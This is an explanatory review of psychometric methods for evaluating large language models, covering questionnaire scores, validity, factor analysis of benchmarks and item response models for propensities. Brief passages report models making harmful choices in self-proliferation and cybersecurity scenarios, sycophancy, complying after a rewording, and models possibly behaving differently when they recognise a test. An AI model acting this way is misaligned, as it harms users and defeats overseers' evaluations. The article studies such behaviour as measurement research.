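# Psychometric evaluation of large language models: criteria beyond benchmark scores

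## Test scores, constructs and what psychometrics adds

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or conscientiousness. Since about 2022, researchers have applied its tests and statistical methods to large language models to learn what a model can do, or tends to do, across many situations rather than on one task. This work, now called LLM psychometrics, has a sizeable literature, but researchers disagree about whether the scores mean anything.

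A typical score comes from *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, in which GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, filled in the Big Five Inventory 20 times. Psychologists use this questionnaire to score people from 1 to 5 on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-5 averaged 4.27 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.66 from earlier data. This difference is not enough to conclude that GPT-5 is more agreeable than most people.

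That conclusion follows only if several conditions hold. The score would have to stay about the same when the statements are reworded or reordered. The ratings behind it would have to move together because GPT-5 has something that can properly be called agreeableness, and not because of, for example, a tendency to choose high numbers. GPT-5 would also have to act agreeably in conversations that don't involve a questionnaire. Finally, the comparison with people is valid only if "agreeableness" means the same thing for a chatbot as it does for a person.

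The other figures in the same results give some reason for caution. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, scored 4.24 and 4.27, so three models of very different ability came out practically level. The standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores scatter) was 0.18 for GPT-5 across 20 runs of the test and 0.72 across different people. Because the first figure measures variation within one model and the second measures differences between people, comparing them does not show that models are more uniform than people.

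### Items, constructs and latent variables

An item is one question, statement or task in a test. An instrument is a set of items, with rules for giving and scoring them, meant to measure some attribute. The Big Five Inventory is an instrument with 44 items. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a paper on socially proactive robots, words two of them as "I am helpful and unselfish" and "I tend to find fault with others". The respondent rates each statement on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

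Agreement with the fault-finding item counts against agreeableness, so the scorer subtracts that rating from 6. Someone who rates the helpfulness item 5 and the fault-finding item 2 scores 5 and 4, an average of 4.5. Contreras notes in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) that 16 of the 44 items are reverse-keyed in this way. These items partly guard against respondents who agree with everything, since someone who chooses 5 for every item scores 5 and 1 on this pair, an average of 3, which is the middle of the scale.

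Agreeableness is a construct, meaning an attribute that a theory defines and that researchers infer from responses. They can't observe it directly, only evidence such as ratings on a form, favours done or insults held back. Reasoning ability is also a construct, but of a different kind. A reasoning test measures capability, or what the test taker can do when it succeeds, while a personality questionnaire aims to measure a behavioural tendency, or what the test taker typically does. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) draw roughly this distinction between cognitive and personality constructs. They add that a construct, when applied to a language model, means a systematic pattern in its responses and implies no inner experience, so calling GPT-5 agreeable in this sense doesn't mean that it feels goodwill.

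To work with a construct numerically, researchers use a statistical model in which an unobserved quantity, called a latent variable, influences the observed responses. The latent variable is part of the model rather than the theory that defines the construct, and it may correspond to something real other than the attribute the instrument is supposed to measure.

Psychologists also distinguish traits, such as shyness, from states, such as nervousness before an exam. In people, the difference is largely that traits last longer. This distinction doesn't fit language models well, because a model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software around it supplies a memory. The closest thing it has to a temporary state is the text in its current context.

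Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across items, occasions, wordings or raters. If GPT-5 scored 4.3 with one wording of the inventory and 3.1 with an equivalent wording, neither score would reliably describe GPT-5.

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects what the test is meant to measure. An arithmetic test made up of long word problems might rank children consistently, but by how fast they read. Because a reliable test can measure the wrong thing, psychometricians also want evidence from outside the test.

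Much of the statistical work starts from a table with one row for each system, one column for each item, and the result in each cell. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls this the response matrix. Contreras built a large one by having 25 models rate 240 statements about chatbot behaviour, 30 times each. Suppose that models which agree with "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" also tend to disagree that they match the length of a response to the complexity of the question. Then the two columns contain some of the same information. Factor analysis uses such overlaps to find a few latent variables, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations among all the columns. It also gives each item a loading, a number for how strongly the item goes with each factor. Contreras arrived at five factors based on 100 of the 240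 items and labelled them responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. A standard rule for choosing the number of factors had suggested 19, but Contreras took most of those for by-products of the method, compared solutions with five to nine factors, and chose five partly because they were easier to interpret. The labels also depend on judgement, since a person chooses them by reading the items in each group. The five factors account for 31.2% of the variation in the answers.

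### What happens when a language model answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The prompt is the text that a user or researcher supplies.

For the Big Five Inventory, Contreras used a prompt that tells the model to read a personality statement, rate how well it fits with a whole number from 1 to 5, and bear in mind that there are no correct or incorrect answers. Each item went into a fresh conversation so that no answer could influence the next, whereas a person filling in a paper form can look back at earlier answers. A template in *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) instead labels the points of the scale, with "a little disagree" for 2, and allows only numbers in reply. Two studies can therefore both report Big Five Inventory scores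 even though they gave their models rather different prompts.

The software usually samples the next token, meaning that it draws one at random according to the computed probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a 4 on one run and a 5 on another. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. A low temperature favours the most likely token, while a high one gives the others more of a chance. If a model assigns a probability of 10% to "3", 60% to "4" and 30% to "5", its answers average 4.2 over many draws. If the software always picks the most likely token instead, every answer is 4, and the results no longer show that the model gave 5 a higher probability than 3.

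Contreras therefore gave every item 30 times at a temperature of 1.0 and averaged the answers. For the seven of the 25 models whose probabilities are available, this average correlated at .999 with the value calculated directly from the probabilities. So researchers can deal with the randomness of sampling by repeating the question, but this doesn't address the effect of the prompt's wording, which is the same in all 30 runs.

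A model's answers to a questionnaire may also reflect its training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. In post-training, its developer adjusts it to follow instructions and behave in preferred ways, using human-written examples and human judgements of its output. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) points out that developers deliberately cultivate a model's dispositions at this stage and publish specifications of the character they intend. A friendly self-description may be just what the developer trained the model to give. The questionnaire alone cannot show whether that training also changed the model's conduct or only how the model describes it.

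Whoever runs a service can steer a trained model with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's input. The prompt may assign a persona, or character, for the model to play. Ye and colleagues note that instructions to role-play can change the personality and values a model exhibits. GPT-5's score of 4.27 therefore may not apply to a debt-collection assistant or a game villain, even if both run on GPT-5.

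Training data may contain the test itself, a problem called data contamination that has no close parallel in ordinary testing of people. The Big Five Inventory has been on the internet for years, along with its scoring key and many papers about it. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 models on four well-known inventories, including this one. Models shown an item and a list of the traits nearly always matched the two correctly, averaging 0.94 on a measure from 0 to 1. This is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems, since anybody who understands English can guess that "talkative" belongs with extraversion. A harder test of memory asked models to reconstruct an item from only the inventory's name and the item's number. Their versions had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real items, about the same as a bare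 definition of the trait, which scored 0.32.

GPT-5's reconstructions, by contrast, reached 0.56, and when Han and colleagues blanked out the key word of an item, it restored the word 79% of the time. They also told models which score an item should produce and let them choose the answer. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, while random answers would miss by 1.7 or more. It could presumably have produced an agreeableness score of 4.27 on request, or one of 1.5. The experiment does not show whether anything like this happens when the prompt simply asks for a self-description.

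### Testing machines since 1964

The idea of giving machines psychological tests is much older than chatbots. Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, described ANALOGY, a program for solving a kind of puzzle common in intelligence tests: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five? The program broke each drawing into parts and worked out how they were related, such as a dot above a triangle. It then looked for rules that would turn A into B, removed detail from each rule until it also turned C into one of the five answers, and chose the answer whose rule had lost the least.

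Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 such questions on a college aptitude test. The median for college-preparatory students rose from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. Evans offered this only as a rough comparison, because the program had not taken a complete test and somebody had to write out the drawings for it by hand as lists of coordinates. Even if the comparison had been exact, the same score would not have meant the same thing for the program as for a student. Schools used these puzzles because students who are good at them tend to be good at other intellectual work. That did not hold for ANALOGY, which could do only geometric analogies.

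The same problem recurred in later decades. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2017) surveyed about thirty such programs. AI researchers largely dropped the subject for some twenty years after the 1960s, and when they returned to it, they often built part of the solution to a particular test into the program. Two papers from 2003 drew opposite conclusions. Sanghi and Dowe wanted to show how easily a machine without intelligence could pass an intelligence test. Bringsjord and Schimanski, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, proposed that the field should be about passing such tests. They called this "psychometric AI" and wanted systems that do well on every established test of mental ability, including creativity, so a specialist program like ANALOGY would no longer qualify.

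Language models changed the situation because they can respond to almost any test that consists of words, without being built for it. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff (2023) already listed four papers from 2022 on the personality of language models, along with others on reasoning errors, moral judgement and creativity. Hagendorff gave this scattered work a common name and method, which is to treat the model as a participant in a psychology experiment and study how its outputs depend on its prompts, without looking inside the network. The purpose was to find patterns of behaviour, whereas benchmarks mostly serve to rank models and push their scores up.

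Ye and colleagues introduced the term LLM psychometrics. Their review covers psychology's experiments and questionnaires, as well as its methods for checking whether a test's scores repeat, whether they reflect the construct, and whether the test works the same way for two different groups.

All of this work measures the language model itself. A related line of research uses language models to measure people, and the two are easy to confuse because both produce personality scores with a model's name attached. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated people's traits from their social media activity, and both rated agreeableness well below what the people reported about themselves. These scores describe the people, so the gap is evidence of how the models perform at assessing personality, not of how agreeable the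 models are.

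## How psychometric evaluation differs from benchmarking

Most published scores for language models come from benchmarks rather than questionnaires. A benchmark is a collection of tasks on which researchers score and compare models, usually by average accuracy. Benchmarks and psychometric tests both combine answers to many questions into a score, but Ye and colleagues argue that this resemblance is superficial. Their comparison, slightly condensed, follows.

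| Feature | Psychometric test | AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Measure an attribute, and show that the test measures it | Compare models on tasks and choose the best |
| Target | Personality or ability | Mostly ability at specific tasks |
| Definition of the construct | Explicit and detailed | Often implicit in the choice of tasks |
| Item development | Systematic and slow, starting from a theory of the construct | Collect questions and label the right answers; less work per item |
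| Number of items | Not necessarily large; quality matters more | Usually very large |
| Test takers | Many, to give stable statistics | One model is enough |
| Statistical model | Latent variable models, such as factor analysis | Usually average accuracy |
| Analysis of results | Reliability, validity, prediction and explanation | High reliability because of length; validity is a lesser concern |

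The comparison somewhat favors psychometrics because it sets good psychometric practice (middle column) against ordinary benchmarking practice (right-hand column). Many researchers have given a personality questionnaire to one or two language models without checking its validity.

### Causes and samples

Most of these differences follow from a disagreement about what a score is. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) contrasts two philosophies of measurement. According to the causal theory, the attribute being measured causes the answers, just as the length of a table causes the reading on a ruler. According to representativism, the items stand for the attribute because they cover all of its aspects or a fair sample of them. Psychometricians have largely moved to the causal theory. Benchmark papers rarely discuss the matter, but Federiakin infers from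 their very long lists of questions that the benchmarks' developers are representativists.

Suppose a company draws 1,000 emails at random from last year's inbox, and a model answers 920 of them correctly. The company can conclude that the model would have answered about 92% of that year's emails correctly, without a theory of why it succeeds. The average is the right summary, more emails would make the estimate more precise, and the company needs to test only one model.

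Now suppose somebody concludes from the same 92% that the model is good at reasoning. This is a claim about what caused the right answers, and there are other possible causes. The emails may have been easy or similar to text in the training data, or answering them may have depended on knowing the refund policy. Testing the model on another 10,000 emails from the same inbox would not rule out any of these explanations.

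Psychometricians try to rule out alternative explanations for scores while they are designing the test. In one common method, evidence-centered design, the developers start with the claim that they want the scores to support. If the claim is that one student has less science literacy than another, they have to show that the scores reflect science literacy rather than mathematical ability or general intelligence, and that the difference is not due to chance or to something irrelevant, such as the students' backgrounds. All of this requires a definition of the ability being measured. Federiakin points out that if one researcher defines mathematical ability as skill at addition and subtraction, and another defines it as skill at multiplication and division, their results could conflict even though both use the same name.

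A sample of emails can represent an inbox because the inbox is a finite list. Mathematical reasoning can show up in endlessly many situations, so nobody can prove that a set of problems represents all of it, however large the set is. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so even a thousand more of them wouldn't show how well a model copes with larger numbers.

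A long test gives a precise score. MMLU, a popular benchmark of general knowledge, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. If a model gets 80% of them right, and the questions are independent of one another, the standard error is only about 0.3 percentage points. This means the model would probably get a similar score on more questions of the same kind, but it isn't evidence that those questions measure general knowledge.

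Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, call the two approaches task-oriented and construct-oriented evaluation. They consider task-oriented evaluation suitable for systems built for a known task. Developers should test driving software on driving, for example, just as examiners test human drivers. Constructs become useful when nobody can list a system's future tasks. A valid score for spatial reasoning would help predict whether a system can find its way around a new environment, recognize a rotated shape and draw up plans for an engine. It could also help explain why a system fails at all three.

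Wang and colleagues write that if a system excelled at communication, clinical reasoning and problem-solving, one could confidently predict its performance as a general medical assistant without testing it on specific medical tasks. Their evidence for such predictions comes mainly from studies of people, in which cognitive ability predicts school grades and personality predicts health and job satisfaction. They warn that relationships found in people may not hold for AI. For example, people who think fast tend to be more intelligent, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. Anyone who wants to use a construct score to predict what a model will do therefore has to check such predictions on models first.

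### Which studies count as psychometric

Ye and colleagues exclude a study from their review if it uses no psychometric methods or principles, or if it reports only performance figures and doesn't characterize "latent behavioral tendencies". They must mean this phrase broadly enough to include abilities, because the review has whole sections on reasoning, learning and other abilities.

A study that gives a model the Big Five Inventory and reports its mean agreeableness counts as psychometric evaluation, because the questionnaire is a psychometric instrument and agreeableness is a tendency. Ye and colleagues accept such studies as the bare minimum but see limited scientific value in them. The mean is very similar to a benchmark score, because the researcher averages the answers and names the result after the test without any evidence that agreeableness produced those answers.

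PATCH is nearly the reverse, a mathematics test with careful psychometric scoring. In *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language models*, Fang, Oberski and Nguyen took 88 questions for 8th-grade students from TIMSS 2011, an international assessment of 56 countries and regions, typically with about 4,000 randomly sampled students from each. They put the questions to four models that can process images, using 11 slightly different versions of the instructions, and marked the answers by hand according to the official guidelines. They then scored models and students both by the percentage of correct answers and with an item response model, which estimates proficiency while allowing for how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong students from weak ones.

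GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, ranked first whether Fang and colleagues used simple percentages or the item response model. With the item response model, however, Hungary fell five places and two of the other AI models overtook Russia. GPT-4V's lead over South Korea also looked more secure with percentages than it was. The two 95% confidence intervals were separate with percentages but overlapped with the item response model, though overlapping intervals don't prove that there is no difference.

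PATCH also shows that psychometric scoring doesn't always require many models. The students' answers had already established how difficult each question was, so Fang and colleagues could have scored a single model. Scoring models this way assumes that questions that are hard for 8th-graders are hard for language models in the same way. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a test validated only on people is valid for models, but they consider it better than an unvalidated benchmark.

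Ye and colleagues consider PATCH psychometrically rigorous, although it measures ability and gives each model a single score. The score estimates proficiency on a defined curriculum, with a stated uncertainty, and comes from a test that underwent years of checks.

### Factors behind the leaderboards

Leaderboards, which rank models by their average over several benchmarks, are another borderline case. The benchmarks are ordinary, but researchers can apply factor analysis to the results, though they have not agreed on how many factors there are. Federiakin found one general factor in data from the Hugging Face leaderboard, whose first version covered 3,792 models. Ilić and Gignac, using 591 models from the same leaderboard, also found a factor common to every benchmark. Burnell and colleagues had earlier found three factors, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling,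 in the results of 29 models.

The small sample of 29 models may be part of the explanation. The three-factor solution scored 0.70 on a fit index for which 0.90 is the usual minimum. But different sets of models and benchmarks can produce different factors even when there are plenty of models.

The general factor might reflect model size rather than an ability. Models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, do better on almost every benchmark, and this alone would make scores on different benchmarks correlate. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) investigated this with 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with problems ranging from Boolean logic to detecting sarcasm. Kearns fitted an ordinary factor model, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few capabilities plus an error specific to that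 subtask. A single factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, and it correlated with model size.

Kearns then made two changes and called the result the structured capabilities model. Capabilities now depend partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters. Scores now rise with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, starting at the level of random guessing and flattening near 100%. In this model the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The largest was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third on problems that require keeping track of many steps.

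Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size, but the results support this less well than they seem to. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when size was included. So the curve apparently broke up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but the measures of fit alone became slightly worse. The three factors also remained correlated with size.

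Another experiment compared the structured capabilities model with observational scaling laws. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size. Observational scaling laws condense a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and use them to predict its performance on other tasks. Kearns withheld one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld subtask to predict the highest 20%.

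The structured capabilities model had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 subtasks and a lower average error than observational scaling laws (1.16 compared with 1.47). This difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one subtask on ordering events in time. Predictions from size alone were much worse, with an average error of 3.56. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think the scores contain information about capabilities that size does not, but little reason to prefer either method of extracting it.

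All of these studies satisfy Ye and colleagues' rule because they use a psychometric method to look for something latent. But factor analysis only shows how scores correlate. Kearns states that the data are observational and cannot establish that capabilities cause the scores, as the causal theory of measurement requires.

### Scales defined in advance

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) define the abilities before looking at any scores, which avoids relying on a particular population of models. Their method, ADeLe, uses 18 written scales to rate what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks,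 giving each question a level from 0 to "5 or above" on every scale. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) measure how a model's success changes as the demand on each scale rises, and convert this into an ability level on the same scale. They can then predict how the model will do on individual questions. A model with an ability of 2 on some scale will probably fail a question that demands 4, even if its other abilities are high. An average score is not much help with such predictions. DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on AIME, for example, gives the same estimate for the easiest problem in the set as for the hardest. In tests with 15 language models, predictions based on demand levels were better than those of several standard methods,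 especially on tasks and benchmarks new to the predictor.

The scales can also show what a benchmark measures. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks lack questions at some levels of the ability they are supposed to test, or make demands on other abilities as well. Some benchmarks are difficult for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, models will fail a question that requires ten correct easy additions more often than a question that requires one, but it demands no more quantitative reasoning.

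Successful prediction is good evidence that the demand levels measure real properties of the questions. It is weaker evidence that there are 18 separate abilities, since the scales are moderately correlated and a different set might predict equally well. Still, this evaluation of ability includes a definition of each construct, a theory of why models fail and a test of its predictions. The approach may also extend to tendencies, or propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same scales in research on measuring them.

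These cases suggest that psychometric evaluation differs from benchmarking in whether researchers have validated the step from the score to the attribute, not in whether they test personality or ability. PATCH and ADeLe measure ability and have most of the features the table lists under psychometrics, whereas an average score from a personality questionnaire may have little beyond the questionnaire itself. Validation is a matter of degree, as the leaderboard studies show, and some benchmarks don't require inferring an attribute. If a company just claims that a model can answer its mail, it only has to defend its sample of emails.

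### Validity in published benchmarks

Many benchmark papers do claim more, and Bean and colleagues examined how well these papers support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 for full review.

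Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested or concerned something with no clear definition, such as harmlessness. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Although 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, the standard for such evidence was low. For example, a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better was enough.

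The way many benchmarks sample questions is a problem even for a representativist, because the argument from the inbox depends on a fair sample of emails and these benchmarks have nothing equivalent. About 39% of the benchmarks relied wholly or partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever questions were easily available. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random from a defined set of tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

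The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and these may be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems, as an example of how to judge validity. They consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time, since models do significantly worse on new questions of the same type. They are less sure that it measures logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension. Fang and colleagues have doubts even about its validity for grade-school mathematics, because the problems cover only algebra, not geometry or data. Whether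 a set of questions is adequate therefore depends on the conclusion drawn from it.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks have practical advantages that psychometric methods often lack. They are fairly cheap to build, and a model, unlike a person, can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. They also work for a single model, so a firm that adapts a model to one specialized job can track its progress on a custom benchmark, whereas factor analysis needs results from many models.

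Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, present two arguments in defense of benchmarking and then reply to them. The first is that a benchmark is an engineering tool for trying out changes quickly, and developers can tolerate some vagueness about what it measures as long as its scores correlate with how well models work later. The second is that the real purpose of evaluation is to predict outcomes such as safety incidents or user satisfaction, and whether the scores correspond to interpretable skills is secondary.

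Jo and Wilson's own experiment gives some support to benchmarking. They tested seven open models on eight kinds of task and compared average accuracy with the ability estimates from an item response model. Both methods generally ranked the models in the same order. Average accuracy will often be good enough for a team that only wants to know which of several models is best at one job. However, the item response model distinguished some models that the averages could not, and it needed fewer questions, so psychometric methods do not always require more testing.

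Jo and Wilson accept quick benchmarks as legitimate, but they argue that an average score already contains assumptions about capability, whether or not anybody states them. These are that all questions are equally informative and that errors are random noise. The second assumption fits language models badly, because a change in wording or formatting can shift their performance systematically. This may do little harm when only the team that produced a score uses it, but it matters more when other people use the score as evidence that AI has become safer or better at reasoning. Jo and Wilson agree that predicting outcomes should remain the final test, but they think an explicit theory makes it clearer what a benchmark is predicting.

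A theory can also be wrong, as an example from the same experiment shows. Jo and Wilson analysed the answers with two models of the skills involved. The first could explain poor film recommendations only by a lack of social reasoning. The second also included world knowledge, and attributed much of the poor performance to a lack of that instead. The second analysis gave the language models markedly higher scores for social reasoning from the same answers.

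## Behavioural tendencies as latent variables

A behavioural tendency is what a model typically does across situations. Suppose a company gives a model access to its files and tells it to free up disk space, and the model asks for permission before deleting anything. If it also asks before sending a payment, overwriting a database or cancelling a booking, the company might call it cautious. Many papers call these tendencies propensities or dispositions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, include biases, stylistic preferences and personality-like traits among them.

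### What attributing a tendency commits us to

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the usual distinction between what a system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). A model may be able to tell a vital file from a useless one and still delete both without asking. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender. Its assignments are worse than they could be, although it has the ability to make better ones.

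Capabilities and tendencies also require different evidence. One success on a hard problem is good evidence of a capability if luck and memorization are unlikely. A tendency is how often a model does something, so a single act is weak evidence of it. The model that asked before deleting may have done so because of one word in the prompt, or because it happened to sample an unlikely token.

*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how often models working as agents make harmful choices, offers some evidence that a model's capability does not always predict its propensity for harm. Its propensity scores correlated only weakly with the models' ratings on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Claude 4 Sonnet had a high rating but a much lower propensity for harm than most of the models rated above it. The paper concludes that propensity is a "distinct and orthogonal axis of evaluation", but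 a weak correlation on one benchmark supports "distinct" better than "orthogonal", which would mean no correlation. Models also made harmful choices more often in cybersecurity and self-proliferation than in other domains, a difference that a single overall score hides.

A persona, unlike a tendency, is a particular character, such as Romero and colleagues' example of a middle-aged grocery-store CEO who has a family, bowls and likes spaghetti. Describing every character a model might play would take hundreds of such details, many of them redundant. A tendency is more general and affects how the model plays the character. Two models told to play this CEO might differ in how readily the character bluffs about a point of law.

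A behavioural tendency, like other constructs applied to language models, is not an inner state. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) treat AI systems as "psychometric subjects" without assuming that they are "psychological subjects" in the human sense.

Attributing a tendency to a model implies that a pattern recurs across situations and will appear in untested ones. "It asked first in nine of ten tests" records what happened, while "it is cautious about irreversible actions" also predicts what the model will do next, and the next test may refute it. If the model is careful with files but reckless with money, the company should replace the general claim with a narrower one about files. Without such predictions the attribution is circular, because "it asked because it is cautious" would only repeat that it asked. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) notes that traits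 guide people's behaviour across contexts, and tests whether the traits that models report do the same.

### Real properties or statistical mimicry

Ye and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether psychometric instruments capture meaningful latent patterns in language models or "merely reflect sophisticated statistical mimicry".

On the realist reading, the pattern is a property of the model. Something in the parameters fixed by training makes the model ask before deleting, in new situations as well as old ones. The most direct support for this view comes from research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits. Researchers can push the activations along one of these directions to make the trait stronger or weaker. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to traits including sycophancy (telling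 users what they want to hear), hallucination and all of the Big Five. If pushing along one direction changes a model's behaviour on many unrelated prompts, it is hard to argue that the pattern exists only in the questionnaire. Such an experiment shows that a direction can produce a trait, but not that the model's everyday behaviour comes from the same direction.

On the mimicry reading, a model that agrees with "I am helpful and unselfish" is continuing a text as a friendly person might, and with another prompt it would continue just as fluently as a misanthrope. The pattern of answers then belongs to the text being imitated. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* raises a similar doubt about whether the psychological profiles that researchers publish for models are real.

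Some sceptics make a narrower objection. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) classifies safety assessments by whether they concern capability or propensity, and by whether they examine a model's internals or its behaviour. It argues that tests which describe a scenario to a model and rate the safety of its reply do not measure how the model will tend to behave across real deployments. This objection is compatible with the view that models have tendencies, which a better test would find.

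A model that imitates caution may or may not have a stable disposition to be cautious. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out that a model may write "I may be wrong" while its confidence remains a poor guide to its accuracy, or refuse a harmful request and then comply after a slight rewording. Such a model imitates caution without being reliably cautious. But a model that learned caution entirely by imitating careful people would still be cautious in the behavioural sense if it asked before every irreversible action, however anyone worded the request. Calling a behaviour mimicry therefore matters to measurement when it implies that the behaviour will not hold in some situations.

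Realists and sceptics about latent traits evaluate models differently. A realist assumes that a caution score estimates a quantity with a true value, so different tests of caution should agree, and the effect of wording is an error to average out. Once the statistical model fits, the realist may extrapolate from it. For a sceptic, the score describes one language model with one prompt in one kind of situation. A different wording may yield a different pattern, with no true value behind both, so it is safer to test the model in the setting where people will use it.

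Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin take a middle position. They require only that a system show statistically detectable regularities across controlled contexts, and they recommend varying the wording, the social pressure and the length of the conversation to see whether the regularities persist. This seems right for most purposes, since both sides make predictions about new situations that experiments can check one tendency at a time. It works less well when a model can recognize a test and behave differently in it. Good behaviour in tests would then be a poor basis for prediction, and researchers would have a practical reason to look inside the model.

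### From capabilities to tendencies

Item response theory is the part of psychometrics that predicts each answer from a property of the test taker and properties of the item. Its standard model for capabilities has a latent variable θ (theta) for the test taker's ability and two numbers for the item: its difficulty b and its discrimination a, which is positive. The model assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success is proportional to the gap between ability and difficulty:

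log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

Solving for the probability of success P gives

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the two-parameter logistic model. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when x is 0. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. If b = 2 and a = 1, an ability of 3 gives a 73% chance of success and an ability of 5 gives 95%. With a = 3 the curve is steeper, and an ability of 3 is enough for 95%.

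In this model, more ability never makes performance worse, but a tendency can often cause failure when it is either too strong or too weak. A language model that never asks permission may eventually delete something important, while one that asks about every temporary file may not finish the job. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, at $15, but a reckless agent chooses the 1% chance and a timid one takes the $10.

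They therefore give each item an interval instead of a single difficulty. The lower limit b_l marks where a test taker has too little of the tendency to succeed, and the upper limit b_u marks where it has too much. On the lottery question the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. The simplest way to turn this into a probability is to multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

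The product has the right hill shape, but its height depends on the width of the interval. With a = 1, the peak is 0.91 for the interval [−2, 4] and only 0.39 for [0, 1]. Such a low peak makes no sense for a question such as whether to take a red pot containing $100 or a blue pot containing $101. The interval is narrow because even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but an agent without that preference should get the question right every time, as it would if the blue pot held $200.

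Dividing the product by its peak would fix the height and cause a new problem. For [0, 1], success at the limits would come out at 0.94, so the limits would no longer mark the points where success becomes a coin toss. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues first make the curves steeper for narrow intervals. If r is half the width of the interval, they replace a with

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

and then divide by the new peak:

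P = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

This is their bilogistic model. At the midpoint, both factors in the numerator equal σ(a′r), so P is exactly 1. At either limit, one factor is 0.5 and the other is close to 1, so P is about 0.5. They prove that for a = 1, P at the limits lies between 0.5 and 0.566, whatever the width of the interval. The exponential term is useful because it grows quickly when the interval is narrow and nearly vanishes when the interval is wide, but it has no psychological meaning.

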